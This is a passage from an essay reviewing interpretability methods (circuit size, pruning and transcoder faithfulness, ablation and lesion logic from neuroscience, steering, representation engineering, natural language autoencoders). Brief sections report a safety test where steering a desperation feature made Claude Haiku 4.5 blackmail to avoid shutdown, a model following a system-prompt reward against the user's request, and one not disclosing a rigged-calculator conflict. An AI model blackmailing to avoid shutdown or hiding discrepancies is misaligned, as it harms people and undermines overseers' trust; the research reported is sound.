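The size of a circuit depends on the unit used to count its parts. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 18% of GPT-2 Small's heads, but each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all possible head-position pairs. Similarly, Arora and colleagues' circuits were much smaller when they counted neurons instead of the numbers in the MLP's output.

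In an attribution graph, "Texas" is a group of features that the researchers assembled by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with *during* and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoder got larger. A graph may therefore have five boxes or fifty features, depending on how much the researcher groups together.

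It also matters how much of the behaviour the circuit has to preserve. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt to four different sizes. The completeness score here is the share of important input that the remaining nodes account for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 55 nodes to 236 adds only 0.17. We would expect this if a few parts contribute a lot and many others contribute a little. Suppose a behaviour has 10,000 parts, and the second contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The top 75 parts then supply half of the total, but reaching 90% takes about 3,800. Two researchers studying the same model could therefore report 75 parts and 3,800 parts and both be right, if one counted the parts needed for half of the total and the other those needed for 90%.

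### Circuits that the model may not use

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with simple English stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, where the correct next word was *is* after a sentence about a man and *when* after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between *he* and *she*, needed about 10 nodes.

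The model had never learned the nonsense task. The pruning method had in effect built a new mechanism from the model's parts by switching off selected nodes. Some nodes changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

In another test, the model had to choose *him* or *her* to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did that, and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must have been choosing the pronoun some other way.

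Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. Most of these tests switched nodes off by setting their activity to zero. Setting it to its average instead might have given more faithful circuits, but the *he* or *she* task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

Attribution graphs can go wrong in a different way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, shows that a transcoder can skip steps that the model takes. A longer write-up describes a small hand-built network with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Its first layer checks whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table that went straight from the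 inputs to the answer.

The sparsity penalty favours having an early feature also write the final answer over having a later feature compute it, because the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features that each write one such vector have a total of 2.

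Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had a much more even spread. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 completes a standard software licence with the word *sell*. With single-layer transcoders, general features for present-tense verbs worked together with features for selling. Results from the cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The general verb features also worked on an invented licence, which supports the first explanation, but nobody knows the true circuit, so the second could still be right.

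If cross-layer transcoders tend to leave out intermediate steps, the Texas step is more credible, because it appeared anyway and the California test supported it. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a transcoder might produce such a path even if the model had none.

### Many parts or no parts

A behaviour can depend on thousands of parts in two ways. Each part may have its own job, as each neuron seems to in the arithmetic circuit. Or there may be no identifiable parts, so that all that matters is how much of the network survives. Lashley made the second claim about rats and mazes.

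That claim is not true of arithmetic in Llama, where a few neurons had large effects and most had very little. If it were true, any 200 neurons in a layer would do as well as the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues selected. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation only. Damage to different parts also causes different mistakes. Suppressing the features for a last digit changed the last digit of Claude's answer but left its size about right. With the Dallas features suppressed, Claude still named a capital, but the wrong one.

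Arithmetic is closer to Hunter's explanation of the maze results, in which several local parts each contribute something different. Counting only correct answers would hide these differences.

These circuits still fit a distributed account if their parts also serve other functions, and many do. For example, the circuit for choosing between names includes induction heads, which are useful in many kinds of text. But the evidence contradicts the stronger idea that the parts are interchangeable.

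It contradicts that idea only for the behaviours that researchers have explained. The error nodes and the three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight might involve parts that the tools missed, or computations with no separate parts. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

One way to tell the difference is to use a proposed circuit to predict a model's mistakes. If only the amount of damage mattered, a researcher could predict how much worse the model would get but not which mistakes it would make. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model which looks for the repeated name should make mistakes if both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that mentioned *Mary* again, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned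 *John* instead.

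## What does removing or changing a part prove?

Most claims about circuits rest on experiments in which researchers remove or change a part and observe the effect on behaviour. The results are hard to interpret because the same failure can have different causes. A stroke patient who can't name a picture may have lost the word, may not see the picture properly, or may be unable to control the muscles of speech. To find out which, we need to know what else the patient can and can't do.

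### Double dissociations

Suppose a patient with damage to the temporal lobes can no longer tell similar shapes apart by sight, but can still do so by touch. The temporal lobes may be specialised for vision, or they may serve both senses and the visual test may have been harder. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber suggested looking for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who has the opposite problem. He called the pair of results a double dissociation. According to Davies's *Double Dissociation*, Teuber thought it was "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a function is specific to an area.

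H.M. and K.F. are a well-known pair of patients with opposite memory impairments. H.M. could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events. K.F., who had damage to the left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. The leading theory held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so K.F.'s learning should have been impaired too. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about the case, he said it was theoretically impossible.

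Shallice later pointed out that some double dissociations need only one damaged system. Take these invented scores out of 100:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient with severe damage | 20 | 40 |

Each patient does better on a different task, but the first patient outscores the second on both. A single system could produce all four scores if performance on task 1 holds up under mild damage and collapses under worse damage, while performance on task 2 falls steadily. To rule this out, each patient has to outscore the other on one of the tasks. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this. Suppose both scores depend on a single resource and never fall as it increases. The first patient's higher score on task 1 then means that this patient has more of the resource, and a lower score on task 2 would mean that the same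 patient has less, which is impossible. H.M. and K.F. pass this stricter test.

Even so, two tasks can dissociate this way while sharing nearly all of their machinery. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines someone who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and someone else with the reverse allergy. The two allergies don't show that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Backup strategies can also create a dissociation. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write, and a person with injured legs can still write from a chair but can't pick fruit.

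Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, produced the effect in a network with 16 hidden units. They trained it to copy a string of eight bits, except that it had to flip the last three if the first four were all the same. This gave 224 ordinary patterns and 32 exceptions. They then removed single units and connections:

| Part removed | Errors on ordinary patterns | Errors on exceptions |
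|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Another hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| One input connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| Another input connection | 41.5% | 0% |

The network had a single layer of hidden units, and Bullinaria and Chater found that the crucial ones did not perform any identifiable function by themselves. A neuropsychologist who saw only this table might still infer separate modules for the rule and the exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater also noted that single units mattered so much partly because the network was small.

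Lesion studies can also miss modules that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system with modules and argues that lesioning such a system will typically not reveal them. Davies seems right to conclude that a double dissociation is ordinary evidence, which supports whichever theory explains it best. K.F.'s case was important because the leading theory of memory could not explain it, while an alternative with a separate route into long-term memory could.

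### Damage at a distance

All of these arguments assume that a lesion affects only the part of the brain it damages. But a lesion can also change distant, intact parts, an effect that the neurologist Constantin von Monakow named diaschisis in 1914. For instance, a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere often reduces blood flow and metabolism in the opposite side of the cerebellum, which has lost some of its usual input.

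Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025), in *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, combined 66 studies of 3,021 patients and found diaschisis in 53% of them. The figure is rough, since it ranged from 28% to 67% depending on the type of scan. It also counts changes on a scan, which may not cause symptoms. *Diaschisis* (2014) reports that the first imaging studies, in the late 1970s, only partly confirmed that the effect mattered clinically.

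*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) provides clear evidence that a remote effect can mislead researchers. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which each rat learned to do with its own precise paw movements. Rats that had permanently lost their motor cortex to a lesion could still do this 5 to 10 days later. But when the researchers silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with a drug called muscimol, the rats performed very badly. One rat that went through both procedures failed under the drug, then did as well as ever ten days after the lesion.

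The discovery began with an accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who leads the laboratory, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy the area completely to see if the effect was the same.

The rats had no chance to practise between the lesion and the test, so they had not relearned the skill. To find out what had happened instead, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood. An area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Silencing Nif reduced the song to something like a young bird's babbling. But birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang normally when they started singing again two days later.

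The researchers then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the birds sang normally again, and by the third HVC's activity during song had also returned to normal. The likely explanation is that input from Nif had kept HVC's cells close to firing, and that the cells adjusted their own excitability once that input was gone. Simulated cells that made such adjustments recovered in a similar way.

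Otchy and colleagues call an area *instructive* for a skill if it supplies information the skill needs. They call an area like Nif *permissive* if it supplies no such information but the skill still fails when the area is suddenly silenced. Brief silencing cannot distinguish the two, so Goltz's rule of counting only permanent losses as evidence looks more reasonable, though it is still too strict.

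A recovered behaviour also doesn't mean the brain is back to its earlier state. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds that regained their song after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory cells in HVC. The song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days, and some of HVC's activity was still abnormal after the song recovered.

### Switching off parts of a network

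A language model's weights don't change while it runs, so it can't recover over several days. But ablation can still disrupt parts that did not need the missing information. Suppose that one neuron always outputs 5, another outputs a useful number *b* between 0 and 4, and a later neuron computes

ReLU(5 + *b* − 5) = *b*

If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the later neuron computes ReLU(*b* − 5), which is always zero, and the useful number disappears. The first neuron seems essential, yet it carries no information about the input. Setting the first neuron to its average instead changes nothing.

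Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the effect of a part *z* on some measure *m* of the output as

*m*(with *z* at its natural value) − *m*(with *z* set to another value)

The value that replaces *z* can be zero, an average, or the value *z* would have had on a different input. Each choice tests something different, so a claim about "the effect of removing a head" is incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

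Later parts of a model can also compensate for a removed part within the same run. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 Small, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts during training, is an obvious possible cause of such backups, and GPT-2's developers had used it. But in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that attention layers compensated for one another in a model trained without dropout. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

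Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) found such self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was incomplete and varied a lot from one prompt to the next. Some of it came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a transformer produces its output, it rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size. If removing a head makes that vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges what remains, including other heads' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda found that this alone could repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

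Ablation can make a part look more important than it is if later parts depend on its mere presence, or less important if they compensate for its loss. Researchers can partly avoid the second problem by also measuring what an attention head adds to the output in the intact model, before any compensation occurs.

### Two redundant units

Perfect backups are worse, because single ablations miss them entirely. Suppose that units A and B both detect the same thing and that either is enough to produce the right output:

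| Units removed | Does the function survive? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

If two parts can compensate for each other's loss, a researcher who removes only one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Methods matter* describes an example in monkeys. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the circuit that moves the eyes. A monkey that permanently loses either one has only temporary trouble making rapid eye movements, but the trouble persists if it loses both.

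Anatomists knew which two structures to test together. Without such a clue, a researcher would have to try combinations. Each of *n* units can be present or absent, so there are 2ⁿ combinations. For GPT-2 Small's attention heads, it's easy to run the 144 ablations that test each head alone and the 10,296 that test every pair, but testing every combination would take about 2 × 10⁴³. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, reports theoretical results showing that the number of tests needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially in the worst case, and that settling for an approximate understanding doesn't avoid the problem.

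The worst case may be rare in trained networks, and tests that require less computation can catch some of what single ablations miss. Removing everything except one unit, for each unit in turn, takes only *n* tests and would show that A and B are each sufficient. This finds nothing if a function needs two units working together, but single ablations would find both of those units. Using both methods therefore catches both kinds of function, though it still misses functions that need, for example, any two units out of three.

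### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method called causal tracing, which restores parts instead of removing them. They gave GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with *Seattle*. They first ran the prompt normally and saved all the activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" to obscure the subject. They then repeated the noisy run, but put back the saved activations at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the probability of *Seattle* returned.

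Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect, most of which seemed to come from the MLPs there. Meng and colleagues then developed ROME, a method that changes the weights of one such MLP. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also gave the new location when they rephrased the question. The edit seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

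In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect for the fact being edited, as they should if tracing finds where that fact is stored. They found almost no such relationship. An edit's success depended heavily on which layer they edited, but knowing the tracing result for the particular fact barely helped predict it. They then tried several other kinds of edit, designed to resemble tracing more closely. Even in the best case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

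Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer, so an edit can override a fact from a place that had little to do with recalling it. In an extreme case, an editing system called SERAC leaves all of a model's weights unchanged and keeps corrections in a separate memory. The system's answers change, even though the original fact was never stored in that memory.

The claim that knowledge is localized in a model can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that a few units are enough to read the knowledge from the model's activations, which probes test. It can mean that changing a few units while the model runs can change what it does with the knowledge, which ablation and causal tracing test. Or it can mean that a small change to the weights can rewrite the knowledge without disturbing much else, which editing tests. Meng and colleagues had good evidence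 for both the second and the third, but Hase and colleagues showed that one could not be inferred from the other.

### Changing a direction

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a direction in the activations instead of a whole layer. In *subspace patching*, they take the component along one direction from one input's run and insert it into another's. If the output changes to match the first input, the direction seems to carry the relevant information. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) showed how this can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units and output are

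*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The network copies its input using only *h*₃, since the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is connected but always zero.

We can patch the direction that points equally along *h*₁ and *h*₂ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The first two units start at (1, 0). Their component along this direction is (0.5, 0.5), and the corresponding component for input 5 is (2.5, 2.5). Replacing the first with the second gives (3, 2), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Ablating the direction instead leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Both tests make it look as if the network represents its input along this direction, although the real computation does not go through it.

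Patching each unit separately exposes the mistake, because only *h*₃ changes the output. The value of *h*₂ is another warning sign, since it has become 2, which never happens when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models and suggested that they could help explain why editing a fact sometimes works in places that don't store it.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad, since some explanations that anyone would accept also meet it. They also attributed the illusions in language models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point is important because a real representation can easily include some units that don't affect later layers, and that alone shouldn't count against it. But the three-unit network is still a counterexample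 to the idea that a successful patch is enough.

Critics once doubted electrical stimulation of the cortex because the current could spread. Steering raises the same doubt, because a steering vector can affect many later components, including some that the feature does not normally influence. Features with nearly the same label can also have very different effects.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and two features related to green were active. Both responded to the word *green* in similar texts, and both directly made similar words more likely. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second did nothing. The researchers then found that the first usually influences later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second usually influences later features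 for web colour codes. When they asked for the code for green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The team tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5:

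| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the team had chosen features that looked alike. Connections helped only modestly, and ten groups is a small sample.

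The same team studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a safety test in which the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses. Strengthening one feature, whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, made the model blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. This is good evidence that the feature can produce blackmail. To show that it does so when nobody is steering the model, the researchers would have to find cases where the model blackmails on its own and check whether suppressing the feature stops it.

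### Lesioning a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete account of the brain against which to check these inferences. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience's methods to a chip that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in early home computers and games consoles, down to each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

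"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled each transistor in a simulated chip, one at a time, and checked whether three games still drew their first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. If one transistor was needed only for *Donkey Kong* and another only for *Space Invaders*, the pair would even form a perfect double dissociation.

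But no transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Transistors form small circuits that do things like add two digits, and during its first moments one game may happen to need a circuit that another does not. The result is unlikely to hold for a fourth game.

Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, as a cell in the visual cortex might. But none of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting that brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but knowing about these signals does not explain how the chip computes.

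One can object that the test was unfair. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and most of what distinguishes the games is in their programs, so there was no reason to expect each game to have its own part of the chip. Parts of the brain do specialise, as the language network seems to. The chip also has little redundancy. A single lesion stopped all three games from working 44% of the time, a far greater effect than losing one nerve cell has on a human brain. And the lesions left transistors stuck in the "on" position instead of removing them, so they could disrupt other parts of the circuit.

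Jonas and Kording acknowledge that generalising from chips to brains requires care, and that they used the methods naively. They also say that the lesions would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. A lesion that stopped only addition would then have pointed to the adder. So much of the problem came from the choice of behaviour. The study is a strong argument against naming a part after the task in which a researcher happened to find it, and a weaker one against lesions in general.

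Interpretability researchers are better placed here, because they can write thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect. They can also combine tests whose weaknesses differ. A strong case that a function depends on a particular part of a model would include the following:

1. Replacing the part's activity with typical values, not just zero, causes a specific failure across many kinds of input, including ordinary text.
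2. The same change leaves other functions intact, and changing other parts of similar size does not cause the same failure.
3. Transferring the part's activity from one input to another changes the output as predicted, without pushing the model into states it never normally reaches.
4. The researchers have looked for backups, by removing likely candidates together and by measuring what each part contributes in the intact model.
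5. The explanation predicts failures on inputs that nobody used to find the part.

Few published circuits meet all five. The "Texas" step in Claude's answer about Dallas does well on the third because of the California test, although that test covered only a few prompts. The experiments on rabbits' learned blinks are among the better examples from either field, because silencing two places on the same pathway separated learning the blink from performing it. Checking only whether the blink was lost would not have distinguished the roles of the two places.

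## How well does the comparison with neuroscience hold?

Researchers can borrow lesions and double dissociations from neuroscience without believing that language models work like brains, but many people do make that stronger comparison. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens a model's activations to the neural activity of a human brain. Ba's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes explaining such activity in terms people can understand as a challenge that both fields share. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay proposed in 2023 that the fields merge, and thought that neuroscience would gain the most, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*

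Others use the history of neuroscience to predict where interpretability is going. They argue that neuroscientists tried to explain the mind through single cells and their connections, found that this failed for anything complicated, and turned to whole populations of cells. They expect interpretability researchers to do the same. The argument usually starts from a 2021 paper by David Barack and John Krakauer.

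### Circuits and spaces

Barack and Krakauer distinguish two views of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains what an animal does by particular nerve cells and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, instead uses the way the activity of a population of nerve cells moves through its state space, which is the set of all activity patterns the population could produce.

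In one well-known experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, some of which drift the same way, and looks left or right to report the direction. A Sherringtonian explains the decision as a chain in which cells in a visual area respond to motion and pass signals to cells in the parietal lobe, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many of the parietal cells do not add up evidence individually, and the running total appears only when researchers combine their activity. A Hopfieldian therefore explains the decision as the path of the whole population's activity through its state space, towards a region for "left" or a region for "right".

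Both sides accept that single cells and populations matter, but they disagree about which explains cognition. For a Hopfieldian, the connections between cells explain the shape of the space, and the population's activity in that space explains cognition, much as a thrower's arm explains a ball's speed and the speed explains the broken window. If so, the path that the activity takes through the space should look much the same whichever of the population's cells researchers record. The view also allows for localization, since Barack and Krakauer accept that a population in one region can have its own function.

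One argument for the Hopfieldian view is that mixed-selectivity cells solve the problem of responding when exactly one of two inputs is present. Barack and Krakauer concede that a single cell could do this without mixed-selectivity cells. The cell could give the inputs weights of 1 and −1 and fire when the total is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The total is 0 when both inputs are present or both are absent, and 1 or −1 when only one is present. But they object that the brain would need a dedicated circuit for every such combination of inputs, and there are far too many combinations.

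They also point out that one can always describe a system of fixed circuits as moving through a space, whereas some systems that move through a space may have no description as circuits. They count this in favour of the Hopfieldian view. But it also means that finding a neat path through a space is not evidence against an underlying circuit.

### Reading whole representations

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction to AI. They classed mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian because it explains models through connections between neurons or features. They proposed studying representations directly instead and leaving out the lower-level details.

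To find a model's representation of a concept such as honesty, Zou and colleagues give the model pairs of prompts that differ in whether they call for honesty, and record the activations for each. They subtract one set from the other and find the direction **v** along which the differences vary most, known as the first principal component. If **h** is the model's activation vector on new text, the weighted sum **v** · **h** indicates how honest the model is being. Adding a multiple of **v** to the activations makes the model more or less honest. Their methods raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

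But **v** is a single direction, so it is mathematically the same kind of object as a learned feature. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) applies the approach to models that write out their reasoning, and again each "representation space" is one direction that stands for one concept. Neither work uses much of the geometry that Barack and Krakauer had in mind. Anthropic's study of line breaking, which describes curves and rotations, comes closer to a Hopfieldian explanation, although mechanistic interpretability researchers wrote it.

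The practical difference is that researchers using representation engineering name a concept first and then find its direction. They don't try to list everything the model represents or trace how it computes anything. This takes little compute, and a similar method beat SAEs on both of AxBench's tests, but finding a direction for honesty does not explain why a model lied.

Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks, even in principle. Image networks with a residual stream can lose entire layers and keep working, and language models show something similar. They call this robustness incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But a circuit can have backups, and GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing between two names has several, each with a function researchers can describe. The layer-removal evidence also relies on overall performance after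 damage, the measure that misled Lashley.

### Describing a state in words

A natural language autoencoder doesn't look for directions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model to work together. The verbalizer receives one activation vector **h**, from about two thirds of the way through the model, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction **ĥ** is close to **h**. The researchers measure success by

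fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

where **h̄** is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries of the text that had led to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Because training could have produced a private code between the two copies, the researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

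The descriptions have already helped explain strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

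The researchers also tested whether the content of a description affects what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with *rabbit*, they changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, the model switched to rhymes such as *mouse* or *house* about half the time. In another test, a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This second test is better evidence because the edit did not include the answer the researchers were looking for.

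But the descriptions contain many false details, and training did not reduce them. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way.

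In one such case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeted one for numbers ending in 92. They used a description of the whole state to form a hypothesis and features to test it. The description also divides the state into parts, the concepts that English has words for, and the model may not divide it that way.

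### For and against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, one of Zou's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott made the broadest case against the mechanistic approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. They add that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

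This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It has little bearing on explaining one behaviour at a time, as OpenAI's researchers did with the 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks. The weather is also an awkward example, because forecasters don't model individual molecules but still divide the atmosphere into small cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours.

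Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that simple explanations leave out the rare cases in which models are most likely to be dangerous. This is a serious problem for circuits that researchers have tested on one kind of sentence, but a single direction for honesty leaves out at least as much.

Their last argument is based on the field's record, including Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying components for one task, and those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. But they also count saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output, even though Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from those maps. The essay also came out before most of the work on neurons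 and sparse models, so its claim that the returns were "roughly nonexistent" would now need more defence.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* is pessimistic for a different reason. It argues that machine-learning researchers now use tools from neuroscience to look for causes, while neuroscientists have begun to settle for prediction, and that the tools don't work well enough in either field. The essay treats a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes. For example, Parkinson's patients who take the drug L-DOPA may get headaches as their symptoms improve, so headaches can help predict improvement. But a painkiller stops the headache without bringing back the symptoms, so the headache did not cause the improvement.

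By that standard, studying whole representations is no safer than studying circuits. Hopfieldian explanations depend on low-dimensional summaries of a model's activity, and the essay cites evidence that such a summary can fit the data it came from but fail on data of a different kind.

Other researchers expect neuroscience to help. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* urges AI researchers to adopt the life sciences' strategies for discovering how a system's parts work together. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For a cash register, the levels are what it computes (a sum), the procedure it follows (adding the last digits and carrying), and the physical parts that carry it out. For a deceptive model, researchers would ask what counts as deception,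 how the model decides when to deceive, and which components are involved. He, Achterberg and colleagues find that most interpretability research is about components and that what the model computes gets the least attention.

This advice would be just as useful if models were nothing like brains. The same is true of the warnings about lesions, since Jonas and Kording demonstrated those on a microprocessor. Only the prediction about the field's future depends on models and brains being alike.

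### The argument by analogy

The prediction rests on four premises:

1. Neuroscientists moved from explaining functions by single cells and their connections to explaining them by the activity of populations.
2. They did so because of what they learned about brains.
3. Features and circuits are the counterparts of single cells and their connections.
4. Language models are like brains in the respects that made neuroscientists change their minds.

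If all four are true, interpretability researchers should expect to give up features and circuits for whole representations.

This history is only partly right. Many neuroscientists turned to studying populations of neurons, but Barack and Krakauer themselves say that many others still look for specific pathways and types of cell. The evidence for specialised regions, such as the language network, has also grown. The prediction also depends on which period of history one chooses for the comparison. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the present to the 1960s, when psychologists stopped studying only behaviour and began to study mental representations and processes. That comparison favours studying both the representations and the algorithms inside models.

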